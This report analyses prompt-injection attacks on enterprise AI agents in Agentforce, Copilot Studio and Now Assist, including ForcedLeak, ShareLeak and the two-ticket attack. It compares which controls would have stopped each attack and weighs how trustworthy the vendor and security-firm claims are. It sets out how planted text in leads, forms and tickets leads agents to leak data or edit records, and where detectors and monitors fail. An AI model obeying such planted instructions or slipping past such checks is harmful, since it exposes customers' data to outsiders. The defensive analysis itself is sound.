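### What the shared-responsibility texts leave open

Microsoft fixed ShareLeak because its software mixed a stranger's words with the operator's instructions, which none of the customer's configuration choices required. The customer had attached the form, connected the lists and added the email tool, so a strict reader of Microsoft's shared responsibility documents could still blame the customer.

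Salesforce's text is just as hard to apply to PipeLeak. It assigns agent design to the customer and threat detection to Salesforce, and a planted lead that makes an agent email other people's details to a stranger could reasonably fall under either.

These texts also don't establish who is responsible for a default setting, so a company can't use them to determine whether leaving discovery on was negligent.

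### The argument that customers are responsible

Only the customer knows what its agents are for. Salesforce can't tell whether a company meant its agent to email strangers or set it up that way by mistake, and Microsoft can't tell whether a column of numbers contains prices that a company's clients must not change. The customer also knows who can fill in its forms and which of its records would do harm if they leaked. If vendors took all the blame, customers would have less reason to limit what their agents can access.

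There is some evidence that companies are careless about access. Kayne McGladrey, a security specialist and senior member of the engineering association IEEE, told VentureBeat that organisations give agents copies of employees' user accounts, and that agents use far more of the permissions than a person would. A salesperson with access to 50,000 customer accounts might open 30 of them in a week, whereas an agent can query them all in a minute.

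This argument applies almost completely to Tenable's travel agent, since its builder chose the tools, data and instructions. It also applies in part to the two-ticket attack, because someone probably had to let an agent edit tickets without approval.

The argument that customer configuration was to blame fails for ForcedLeak, BodySnatcher, ShareLeak and the faulty filter in SalesBleed. Even a careful customer could not have removed Salesforce's lapsed domain, replaced ServiceNow's shared secret or changed how Copilot Studio assembled a prompt. It could only have given up the form or the agent's access to data, and choosing to use a product's features does not make a customer responsible for flaws in them.

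### The argument that vendors are responsible

A vendor chooses a default knowing fully how the feature works, and that default applies to every customer who doesn't change it. Many of those customers don't know the setting exists. AppOmni says that even platform administrators are mostly unaware of the components that connect one agent to another. It gives no figures, and it sells software that finds risky settings, but the claim is plausible because Now Assist sets up so much automatically.

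Vendors can also correct a bad default easily. Salesforce changed the confirmation setting for ten actions in two announcements. Its restriction on web addresses was mandatory, TechNadu reported, so it reached every customer. If customers had to make such changes themselves, the least attentive ones would stay exposed.

Most of the findings in the table support this argument. Vendors can also change a default even when this inconveniences some customers, as Salesforce reportedly did for emails. ServiceNow therefore needs a better reason for leaving discovery on by default than that some customers use it.

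The argument does not cover what customers build themselves. No default from Microsoft would have specified which bookings in Tenable's agent belonged to which traveller. Defaults also protect only the customers who keep them. If approval becomes tiresome enough, a company will switch it off, and it is then much more clearly responsible for its own exposure than before.

### Opt-in discovery and the objection about automation

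Costello thinks communication between agents should be off until a company turns it on. He told AdExchanger that the only way to fix the problem would be to put a human in the loop, and acknowledged that this would undercut the point of hands-off automation. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that if a person has to approve every operation, "it's not really an agent", just someone clicking through its actions.

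Paz's objection is a good one against requiring approval for everything. If a company's agent answers 200 enquiries a day, an employee would have to read 200 drafts and would soon stop reading them properly. But Salesforce asked for less than Paz describes. In Capsule's demonstration, the agent looked up leads and sent an email, so requiring confirmation for emails would have interrupted it once. Confirming an email takes a few seconds for an employee who has just asked the agent to reply to a customer.

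This argument is even weaker against opt-in discovery, which requires one decision per company instead of one per action. After that, the agents can work together as freely as they do now.

ServiceNow has a better reply to Costello. It sells specialised agents that cooperate, and if discovery were off by default, an employee's request that needed two agents would fail until an administrator found the right setting. Companies that then turned discovery on would also be as vulnerable to the two-ticket attack as before.

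Even so, opt-in discovery seems the better default. Companies that don't need it would never be exposed by it, and the others would have a chance to check which of their agents read text from outsiders before turning it on. Letting companies opt in each agent separately would help more, because a single switch for the whole tenant would again make every published agent available to all the others on its team.

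Capsule's position is awkward because it criticises Salesforce for insecure defaults yet rejects the approval step that Salesforce offered. Its other proposals, according to CSO Online, are strict controls on outgoing email, narrower permissions, input validation, and filters that separate data from instructions. The first two could work as defaults without a person approving each email. The filters would have to make that separation reliably, which the models cannot do.

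### What the model's weakness explains

Noma, quoted by The Hacker News, attributed ForcedLeak partly to a model that "lacked the ability to distinguish" data from instructions. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the software company Reputation, told VentureBeat the same about ShareLeak. If they are right, neither the vendor nor the customer can remove the basic fault. Vendors can still close individual attack routes, and customers can tighten their settings to reduce the damage if an attack gets through.

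This explains the pattern in the table better than blaming either the vendor or the customer. Salesforce and Microsoft each closed one attack route, and researchers then found another on the same platform.

The model's weakness does not explain every finding, and it is a convenient excuse for both vendors and customers. BodySnatcher involved no prompt injection, and renewing a domain or checking who owns a booking does not depend on the model.

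The weakness was also publicly known before any of these products went on sale to companies as agents. In its alert about trusted addresses, Salesforce assumed that some injections would succeed. A vendor that expects this has to choose defaults that limit the harm, and a customer that has been told of the risk has to choose tools and permissions with the same expectation.

Responsibility depends on who could see and change the condition that let an injected instruction cause a loss. For ShareLeak that was Microsoft, and for the price in Tenable's test it was the builder. Vendor and builder share responsibility for the two-ticket attack, because ServiceNow made it possible for a ticket-reading agent to call a ticket-editing one, and whoever let the second agent work without approval removed the step at which a person could have refused.

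## Which settings would have stopped each attack

A customer can change what its agents read, what they do and what their answers can contain, but it can't retrain the model behind them. No single setting would have stopped all six main attacks: ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed on Agentforce, ShareLeak and Tenable's travel-agent attack on Copilot Studio, and the two-ticket attack on Now Assist. Narrower tool permissions would have come closest, but they also prevent agents from doing some of the work companies want them to do.

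### How each control compares with each attack

The entries in the tables apply to a customer who had set the control correctly before the attack and changed nothing else. "Stops" means the control would have prevented the harm the researchers showed. "Limits" means it would have prevented part of the harm or made the attack less likely to succeed. "Tested" marks results that researchers saw in practice. The other entries are inferences from how the attack and the control work.

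| Control | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing web addresses from answers | Stops, unless the lapsed domain is on the trusted list | No effect: the data left by email | Limits (tested): the filter missed some addresses until August 2026 |
| Approval for emails, edits and posts | No effect: the agent only looked up leads and displayed an answer | Limits: the employee can refuse the email but may not read it | Limits: covers posts in Slack but not the image |
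| Separate agent teams | No effect: one agent did everything | No effect: one agent did everything | No effect: one agent did everything |
| Narrower tool permissions | Stops, if the agent can read only the lead the employee named | Stops, if the agent can read only that lead or can't send email | Limits: protects other records, but phishing posts remain possible |
| Masking sensitive data | No effect: unavailable for Agentforce | No effect: unavailable for Agentforce | No effect: unavailable for Agentforce |
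| Injection detector | Limits, if it checks leads as well as employees' requests | Limits, on the same condition | Limits, on the same condition |
| Monitoring | Limits: may reveal the lookup after the data has gone | Limits: may reveal the email after the agent has sent it | Limits: may reveal the lookup or the Slack post afterwards |

| Control | ShareLeak | Tenable's travel agent | Two-ticket attack |
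|---|---|---|---|
| Removing web addresses from answers | No effect: the data left by email | No effect: the attacker read the answers in the chat | No effect: the data stayed inside ServiceNow |
| Approval for emails and edits | Limits: an employee could refuse the email | Limits: staff could refuse the price change, but card details would still leak | Limits: the administrator could refuse the edit |
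| Separate agent teams | No effect: one agent did everything | No effect: one agent did everything | Stops: the agent reading the ticket can't reach one that edits |
| Narrower tool permissions | Stops, if the agent can email only approved recipients | Stops, if the tools reach only the customer's own booking and never the price | Limits: a service desk agent may still need to edit tickets |
| Masking sensitive data | Limits, if the values stay hidden in outgoing email | Limits: could hide card numbers but not protect the price | Limits: software can't easily recognise confidential free text |
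| Injection detector | No effect (tested): it flagged the request, but the data left | Limits: could catch the request for a list of tools, but probably not the plain request for bookings | No effect (tested): the protection was on |
| Copilot Studio's check before each tool call | Limits: may block the email | Limits: may block lookups that follow the request for a list of tools | Not available in Now Assist |
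| Monitoring | Limits: may reveal the email afterwards | Limits: may reveal the repeated lookups | Limits: may reveal that a request for a category led to an edit |

### Removing web addresses from answers

PromptArmor, which sells risk assessments of AI products, calls Salesforce's removal of untrusted web addresses a "powerful defense". It reasons that data theft through images, phishing links and fake login screens all require the attacker's address to appear in the displayed answer. Software can remove that address without detecting whether an attacker has influenced the model.

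In an analysis that was online by June 2026, PromptArmor claimed that the browser "never makes the request". Zenity told Salesforce that same month that some addresses got past the filter, so the claim held only for addresses that the filter recognised. PromptArmor did acknowledge that the filter covers only part of the risk.

The list of trusted addresses takes work to maintain. According to TechNadu, an administrator needs two permissions to edit it, "Customize Application" and "Modify All Data". The second lets its holder change any record in the company's Salesforce system, so a careful company gives it to few people. Employees who need a new link in an agent's answers have to wait for one of those people to add the address.

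### Approval and approval fatigue

In Now Assist, the builder can choose supervised execution for each tool. To let ServiceNow's own service desk agents run autonomously, the customer must copy the workflow, then activate the copy and its agents, according to ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management* (2025). For the workflow to start by itself, the customer must also activate a trigger.

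Requiring approval helps only if the request goes to someone other than the attacker. In Tenable's test, the attacker was the agent's user and would have received any confirmation question asked in the chat. The travel company would have needed to send the request to an employee instead, who would then have had to review every date change.

People also stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose a salesperson approves 40 emails a day and one in 10,000 contains stolen data. She would see one about every 250 working days, and few people would still be checking each message carefully by then.

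A better confirmation box would help by flagging what is unusual. A warning that an email to one customer contains 30 other customers' addresses would be much easier to act on than a long draft with a confirm button.

### Keeping agents apart

AppOmni recommends small teams with only the agents needed for one task. If the ticket-categorising agent had been on a team without the Record Management agent, the Orchestrator could not have found an agent to edit the ticket. AppOmni acknowledges that an attacker could still use planted text to misuse the team's remaining tools.

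ServiceNow offers two other ways to restrict discovery, but both also limit how employees can use agents. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025) lists a setting for the whole Virtual Agent chatbot. If an administrator sets it to "NEVER", the chatbot still answers questions but uses no AI agents. According to its *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, administrators can also make a single agent undiscoverable, but the same switch controls whether the agent starts when an employee's request matches it. Putting agents in separate teams avoids this problem, though a request that needs agents from two teams will fail or require a fixed workflow.

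### Giving tools less reach

Tenable advises companies to first list every system and data store an agent's tools can reach, then judge how sensitive the data is and split the stores where necessary. For its own travel agent, this would have meant moving the card details somewhere the booking tools couldn't read.

For the three Agentforce attacks, the equivalent setting would let the agent's tool read only the lead the employee named. The planted text could still include a request for other customers' details, but the tool would have none to return. The agent would also be unable to tell a salesperson which other customers resemble that lead.

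Limiting how much data a tool returns would be less disruptive. According to Claw Times, Capsule found no cap on how much data PipeLeak could take. A tool that returned at most five leads per request and allowed only one request per conversation would have limited the theft to a handful of addresses. Without the one-request limit, the agent could call the tool again, as Tenable's did.

Customers have less freedom to restrict agents that the vendor supplies. ServiceNow's service desk agents come with preset roles, and a customer that limits the agents' access by role has to keep those roles on the list. If the preset roles allow an agent to edit tickets, the customer may have to build its own version of the agent to prevent this.

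### Masking sensitive data

Data masking replaces sensitive values with placeholders before text reaches the model. Salesforce's training unit *Follow the Prompt Journey* shows an example in which a customer's name becomes "NAME_1" and his address "ADDRESS_1". Salesforce can find sensitive values by their pattern, such as the number of digits in a US social security number, or by labels that mark a database field as sensitive. The software then restores the original values in the model's answer so that the employee can read them.

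PromptArmor recommends turning on data masking, because a model can't encode and leak data it has never seen. This doesn't help with Agentforce, since Salesforce has disabled masking for it. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* explains that masking slowed the agents down and interfered with their planning, and that many customers reported less accurate answers. For example, an agent asked to find accounts similar to a given one needs to know what that account is like. Salesforce's training unit and its privacy FAQ confirm that masking is off for agents. It remains available for other features, such as suggested replies to customers.

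Administrators could easily believe they have this protection, because Salesforce's *The Enterprise AI Agent Era* lists configurable masking among the safeguards between an agent and the model, and PromptArmor gives directions to the settings page.

Masking might not stop an attack like ForcedLeak even if Salesforce turned it back on. The model could write "EMAIL_1" into the image's address, and the software could then replace the placeholder with the real email address before the browser requested the image. This depends on where in the answer the software restores values, and nobody has published a test. PromptArmor's reasoning is stronger for attacks that make the model encode the data first, because the model would encode only the placeholder. But masking is mainly meant to keep data from the company that runs the model, rather than to protect against planted text.

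### Injection detectors

Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a classifier that checks each user's prompt before it reaches an agent and estimates the probability that it is an attack. Salesforce trained it on public examples, artificial ones and prompts typical of customer databases. The training categories include role-play, attempts to override the system's rules and requests for personal data.

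Salesforce's description covers users' prompts, but in all three Agentforce attacks the employee's prompt was harmless and the hostile text was in a lead, so a detector that checked only the prompt would have found nothing. A detector that also checked the records an agent retrieves might have caught some versions of the attacks, though Noma's numbered questions looked much like a customer's enquiry.

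PromptArmor reports that the detector is still in beta and that Salesforce "appears" to train AI on the data of customers who turn it on. Salesforce doesn't confirm this in its article on the detector. In *LLM Data Masking*, Salesforce promises not to train generative models on customer data without consent, but a detector is a classifier, and accepting the beta terms might count as consent, so both statements could be true. A company with sensitive records should read the terms before turning the detector on.

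In July 2025, ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2025) described a detector in Now Assist Guardian that logged attacks and blocked them only if an administrator chose that option. By March 2026, blocking was the default, according to the document's 2026 version. Detection was on for all Now Assist skills (ready-made AI functions) except "Platform" skills and those that customers build.

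The detector may only have logged Costello's two-ticket attack, which could explain why the attack succeeded with the protection on. The newer default might not have stopped it either. ServiceNow says this setting blocks the model's response, but the attack did its harm by editing a ticket. If the software blocks only the final answer, the edit will already have happened.

Guardian's default threshold is medium, which flags "clear or moderate" attempts. An administrator can lower it to catch weaker signs of an attack, but this causes more false alarms. Guardian checks tools that agents reach through MCP, a standard for connecting AI software to outside services, only if the customer turns that check on.

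Copilot Studio also has built-in detection, but ShareLeak got past this kind of protection before Microsoft's patch. Microsoft therefore overstates the protection when it calls custom agents "secure by default" and says they block hostile text from users and outside content.

### Copilot Studio's check before each tool call

Customers can add a second check that examines each tool call before the agent makes it. Copilot Studio sends a security service the recent conversation, the results of earlier tools, the proposed inputs and the model's reasons for choosing the tool. The service can be Microsoft Defender, another company's product or the customer's own software. If the service flags the call as dangerous, the agent stops and tells the user that it has blocked the message.

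Microsoft (2026) published an example similar to ShareLeak on 23 January, eight days after patching that flaw. In it, an employee plants instructions in a SharePoint document. The agent reads a confidential file and tries to email it to an outsider, but Defender blocks the email. In another example, an attacker questions a public chatbot to learn what it can do, as Tenable's researchers did, and Defender blocks the tool calls that follow.

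These examples are a vendor's illustrations of its own product, and they don't include success rates or false-alarm counts. The check is still more likely to catch an attack than a detector that reads only the incoming text, because an email to an unknown address looks suspicious however the attacker worded the request. It would have more trouble with Tenable's lookups, which used the tool and list the agent was meant to use.

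This check is off until someone sets it up. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, Defender's version must be configured in both the Defender portal and Power Platform, the system that manages Copilot Studio, and this may involve two administrators. The check doesn't run on older "classic" agents, which follow fixed conversation paths.

By default, the agent goes ahead with the tool call if the security service doesn't respond within one second. Microsoft offers a setting that blocks the request when the service fails or responds too late. A company whose agents can send email to outsiders should choose this setting, even though its agents will stop working whenever the service does.

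It is also unclear whether Microsoft considers the check finished. A Microsoft notice reposted by itelio announced general availability for 10 December 2025, but *Control 1.8*, a guide to securing these agents, found that in May 2026 the documentation for the Defender version still suggested it was in preview. Using an outside service also carries a privacy risk, because the provider may store the conversation in another region under its own rules.

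### Monitoring what agents do

AppOmni suggests comparing the task an employee gave an agent with the tools the agent then used. This would work well for the two-ticket attack, in which a request to categorise one ticket led an agent to read a second and overwrite the first. It would work less well for ForcedLeak, because the employee had asked the agent to answer a lead's questions, and looking up leads is a normal way to do that.

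The two-ticket attack would not have triggered Now Assist's automatic limits on runaway agents, because it needed only one edit to one ticket. One limit aborts an agent's run if the agent has already made five matching updates to a record within 15 minutes. Another, the "kill switch", reacts when agents run repeatedly on at least 25 records, and by default it only warns.

All three vendors offer more general monitoring. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* list email alerts for unusual behaviour. Microsoft collects audit logs for Copilot Studio agents, and Salesforce sells Event Monitoring as one of its advanced security products. Someone still has to read the alerts, and an attacker may already have the data by then.

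### Which controls work whatever the model does

Ordinary software removes web addresses, keeps agents on separate teams and enforces tool permissions. These controls don't depend on the model recognising an attack, so writing more persuasive text doesn't help an attacker get past them. They can still fail, as the address filter did in SalesBleed, but engineers can find and close the particular gap that caused the failure.

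Approval also works outside the model if software enforces it, but not if it is only written into the agent's instructions. Enforced approval still depends on an attentive employee. Injection detectors and Copilot Studio's check before tool calls depend on a classifier or similar software judging correctly. Masking depends partly on such judgments, because Salesforce finds some values by fixed patterns and others by machine learning.

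A company with a public lead form should first restrict what the agent can read after it opens a lead, because this limits the loss however an attacker gets data out. If the agent's job requires wider access, the company has to rely on blocking each way the agent could send data out. It should also require employees to approve the agent's emails, even though some will approve emails they shouldn't.

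## The security firms behind the findings

Much of the advice on protecting these agents comes from firms that sell protection for them. Noma, AppOmni, Zenity, Capsule and Tenable discovered the attacks, named most of them and often gave the first assessment of how serious they were. Without these firms, the public would know very little about attacks on Agentforce, Now Assist or Copilot Studio. But each firm stands to gain customers when companies worry about such attacks.

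### What each firm sells

Noma is an Israeli start-up founded in 2023 that had about 40 employees in 2025, according to Asia Business Outlook. Its platform looks for weaknesses in companies' AI systems and monitors the risks. SiliconANGLE's *AI security startup Noma Security closes $100M funding round* (2025) reports that Noma announced $100 million in new funding on 31 July 2025. CTech's *Noma Security raises $100 million to defend against AI agent vulnerabilities* puts the total it raised in less than two years at $132 million.

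Noma told Salesforce about ForcedLeak only three days before announcing its funding. Investors almost certainly agreed to the funding before the disclosure, so publicity about the attack can't explain it. But coverage of the attack did bring Noma's business to more readers' attention. SecurityWeek's ForcedLeak story described Noma as having recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform.

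Capsule disclosed ShareLeak and PipeLeak when it launched in April 2026. The company started in Tel Aviv in 2025 and raised $7 million, according to CTech's *Capsule Security raises $7 million Seed to secure enterprise AI agents*. Its software watches agents while they run and can block an action before it completes. Ynetnews' *Capsule Security targets fast-growing AI agent security gap* says the disclosures were meant to demonstrate the risks. Capsule also released ClawGuard, a free tool that adds a check before an agent calls a tool.

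Microsoft's customers had to wait 90 days after the patch to learn how ShareLeak worked. This timing suited Capsule better than it suited them, but Capsule may have had other reasons to wait, such as Salesforce's work on PipeLeak.

AppOmni started in 2018. *AppOmni launches AgentGuard to secure ServiceNow AI agents* (MacAndrew, 2025) covers both the launch of its AgentGuard product and its Now Assist research. AgentGuard lists a company's agents and their permissions, checks their settings, blocks suspected prompt injections, and can quarantine users it identifies as malicious. Costello, who discovered the two-ticket attack, wrote in his post for AppOmni that he had built AgentGuard. The same page offers companies a free assessment of their ServiceNow installation.

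Zenity, founded in 2021, sells software for monitoring and controlling AI agents. It also maintains the AI Agents Attack Matrix, a public catalogue of attack methods that outsiders can contribute to. Tenable was founded in 2002, and most of its business doesn't depend on AI agents, but it ends its post about the travel agent by directing readers to one of its products, Tenable AI Exposure.

### Why security firms do this work

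Researchers need a tenant they can attack without harming anyone. A firm whose product connects to Salesforce or ServiceNow already needs such tenants to develop and test its own software. Tenable built its travel agent in an existing Copilot research environment. Noma switched on Web-to-Lead in an installation it controlled, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users.

These firms also know particular platforms unusually well. AppOmni's business is finding settings that create security holes in ServiceNow and Salesforce, according to AdExchanger, so Costello had reason to study the little-known components behind the two-ticket attack. He applied that knowledge again in BodySnatcher, where he used the same Record Management agent.

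Direct payment is a weaker motive. Microsoft paid Zenity $8,000 for reporting the emailed injection against a Copilot Studio agent, according to the timeline in *AgentFlayer* by Zenity Labs. Microsoft rated that flaw critical, but the payment would cover little of a security researcher's annual salary. One large customer who found Zenity through the report could easily be worth more.

A finding also gets a firm into the news. Noma shared its research with The Hacker News (2025) and Hackread, and each published an article about it. Such coverage can make one firm's claim look like several independent reports. For example, VentureBeat and Help Net Security carried the same two paragraphs about Capsule's discoveries, almost certainly from Capsule's launch announcement.

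### Why other testers' work is less visible

Under a bug bounty, a vendor pays outsiders who report flaws in its products, and it can do so without telling its customers what they found. Aonan Guan and a team from Johns Hopkins University took access keys from three AI coding agents, according to ThreatCluster's copy of an article from The Register. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each paid them a bounty. None of the three issued a CVE number or a public advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

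Guan said some users were still running vulnerable versions and might never find out. These coding agents are different products from Copilot Studio, but they show that the public can learn little from a bounty unless the researcher also speaks to the press. A freelance researcher who has been paid has less reason to do so than a firm with something to sell.

The vendors' own tests are even harder to assess. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2025) confirms that Agentforce underwent security testing and describes the scope, but leaves out the findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many flaws Salesforce found before Noma, Capsule or Zenity could. Salesforce has good reason not to publish weaknesses it hasn't fixed. After a fix, secrecy protects customers less, but the company still gains little by disclosing them.

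Academics usually publish their methods and results in full. However, Chen and colleagues built imitations of business services, and Triedman and colleagues used open-source toolkits. Researchers can repeat an attack hundreds of times on such systems, but they can't use them to find a lapsed domain in Salesforce's real security policy. Researchers at Salesforce and ServiceNow have also published controlled tests, though not of Agentforce or Now Assist.

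Government bodies have mostly contributed guidance and classification. NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained the general problem, and CISA added its assessment to MITRE's ShareLeak record within two days of publication. The assessment helps companies decide what to deal with first, but it doesn't show whether anyone else has reproduced the attack.

### Dramatic claims

Alarming names such as BodySnatcher and SalesBleed make attacks easier to remember but indicate little about the danger, so the descriptions of the attacks matter more. Zenity Labs' heading for its Copilot Studio result refers to stealing a company's entire customer database, but the text below it describes extracting dozens of records, as many as fitted into one email, from a simplified copy of a real agent. The agent also sent out a complete knowledge file in the same test, but that file had only about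 ten rows.

Capsule's wording is easier to defend. The firm called ShareLeak critical, which was Microsoft's own label. In its announcement, it also called both flaws "zero-day" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. That was presumably true when Capsule found them, but Microsoft had fixed ShareLeak three months before most readers saw the phrase.

AppOmni's claims became more alarming in its product publicity. MacAndrew quoted Costello as warning that companies not closely examining their settings were "likely already at risk". MacAndrew's article leaves out a condition from Costello's own post, that the tools must be able to run without approval.

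Other organisations exaggerated the findings further. Varonis, another security company, relied on Noma's published research when it called ForcedLeak "actively exploitable" and urged immediate action. Noma had published that research 17 days after Salesforce started removing untrusted addresses from agents' answers. The OECD's database lists Capsule's demonstrations as an "incident", so a researcher counting incidents there could mistake a security firm's test for a real theft.

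### Missing failures and missing platforms

None of the five firms published how many of its attack attempts failed. Tenable comes closest, reporting one refusal by its travel agent, while the others mostly show the version of the attack that worked.

Failed projects leave even less trace. Suppose 20 teams test similar agents and only one gets data out. The successful team publishes a post, and the other 19 publish nothing. Readers see one success in one test, although the true result was one in 20. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering clinical trials before they know the results. Security firms have no such custom, so the number of unsuccessful tests of Agentforce or Copilot Studio is unknown.

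The firms also chose platforms that their own products support. AgentGuard was built for ServiceNow, which MacAndrew says 8,400 businesses use. Capsule attacked Copilot Studio and Agentforce, and its product works with both. This focus partly serves the public interest, because one flaw in a large platform can affect many customers. But a smaller vendor may have no published flaws only because no researchers have examined it.

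### Remedies that the firms sell

Every firm recommended something close to its own product. Noma's advice, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, included detecting prompt injection in real time. AppOmni recommended continuous monitoring with its AgentGuard product. Tenable advised companies to map what their agents can access and track what the agents do, then linked to its product for securing AI systems.

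Much of the firms' other advice is useful without an extra security product, including AppOmni's recommendations on approval and separate teams and Tenable's on editable fields.

In its commentary on ForcedLeak, Zenity argues that vendors can't completely patch these risks, and that companies therefore need a dedicated security layer around their agents. David C, who sells no such product, agrees that there is no complete fix. But Zenity's sales argument goes further than the evidence. A security layer that has to recognise hostile text can also miss it, as Zenity itself argued about Microsoft's classifier.

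AppOmni's post has a similar gap. Costello showed that ServiceNow's protection did not stop his attack, then recommended AgentGuard, but he did not report repeating the attack with AgentGuard on or how often the product raises false alarms. Office 365 for IT Pros also notes that outside products can work only with the data and controls Microsoft makes available.

### Reasons to trust the findings anyway

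Vendors have the opposite incentive, since admitting a flaw can embarrass them and cost them money, so their confirmations are good evidence. On 13 March 2025, 20 days after Zenity reported its emailed injection, Microsoft confirmed the underlying behaviour on its own side. The writer of Office 365 for IT Pros, who is wary of hype in such reports, took this one seriously because Microsoft's security response team had.

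A vendor may confirm a finding without confirming everything the security firm claimed about it. Salesforce acknowledged ForcedLeak but did not endorse Noma's warnings about years of customer history.

The firms also published enough detail for others to check parts of their work. Noma published the text it had planted, which let Willison explain the attack step by step. AppOmni gave the exact name of the ServiceNow setting that overrides supervised execution, so an administrator can check whether it is off. This much public detail would make an invented attack easier to expose.

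Most of these findings were published through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the vendor privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Noma waited 59 days after its report, according to the timeline in Security Affairs, and Capsule waited 142 days before explaining ShareLeak. Zenity published SalesBleed after Salesforce had finished its changes. This practice protects customers and lets the vendor dispute a finding before publication.

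Comments from rival firms are a weaker check on the findings. Aim Labs called Noma's ForcedLeak a variant of its own EchoLeak, and Zenity said ForcedLeak's trigger method mirrored Prompt Mines, an attack Zenity had shown against Salesforce a month earlier. Both firms had a reason to make Noma's work look less original, and neither disputed that the attack worked. But both also sell AI security, so they would gain little by persuading customers that the danger wasn't real.

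### Which attacks other teams have repeated

No other team is publicly known to have independently reproduced any of the seven findings below by running the same attack and reporting the result. The closest evidence to a reproduction is a vendor's confirmation. Similar attacks by other teams also support some of the findings.

| Finding | Vendor's response | Support from other teams |
|---|---|---|
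| ForcedLeak | Salesforce confirmed it and released patches | Capsule and Zenity later made Agentforce follow text in leads |
| PipeLeak | Salesforce reportedly addressed the described scenario | Noma and Zenity used the same entry point, but not email |
| SalesBleed | Salesforce made repairs | Noma and Capsule used the same entry point, but did not test the filter |
| ShareLeak | Microsoft confirmed it and issued a CVE number | Zenity had made another Copilot Studio agent email data to an outsider |
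| Tenable's travel agent | None reported | Zenity had made another Copilot Studio agent reveal its tools |
| Two-ticket attack | ServiceNow called the behaviour intended | Triedman and colleagues got similar results with other software |
| BodySnatcher | ServiceNow repaired it and published a CVE | None known |

The best-supported result is that Agentforce follows instructions in a lead's text, which three firms observed separately. Other details rest mainly on one firm's account. For instance, only Zenity has described finding the addresses that Salesforce's filter missed, and only AppOmni has described using Now Assist agents to give an attacker the administrator role.

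The attacks that Salesforce and Microsoft confirmed by fixing the underlying flaws are among the hardest to reproduce, because both companies run these agents on their own servers. An outsider can't go back to Agentforce as it was in August 2025. With software that customers install, a researcher can often obtain an old version and try the attack again.

The two-ticket attack and Tenable's test should be easier to reproduce, because neither led to a reported change in the product's behaviour. Another team could build the same travel agent from Tenable's description, record which model it used, ask the agent for three bookings 100 times, and publish the failures.

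### How to use a security firm's report

A reader can reasonably accept that an attack worked at least once in the set-up the firm describes, especially if the vendor confirmed it. The conditions the attack needed are often the most useful part of the report. An administrator who reads Costello's post can check which agents share a team and which tools run without approval, whether or not they accept AppOmni's view of how dangerous the defaults are.

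Measuring success rates requires controlled tests, counting exposed companies requires vendors' data, and establishing criminal use requires investigations of real incidents. A security firm may contribute to any of these, but a single successful demonstration can't replace them.

Claims about a security firm's own product also need separate evidence. A company considering AgentGuard or Capsule's software could plant harmless instructions in a test tenant, then run the same requests with the product on and off. The test should include ordinary customer messages, because a product that blocks every attack may also block much of the company's legitimate work.
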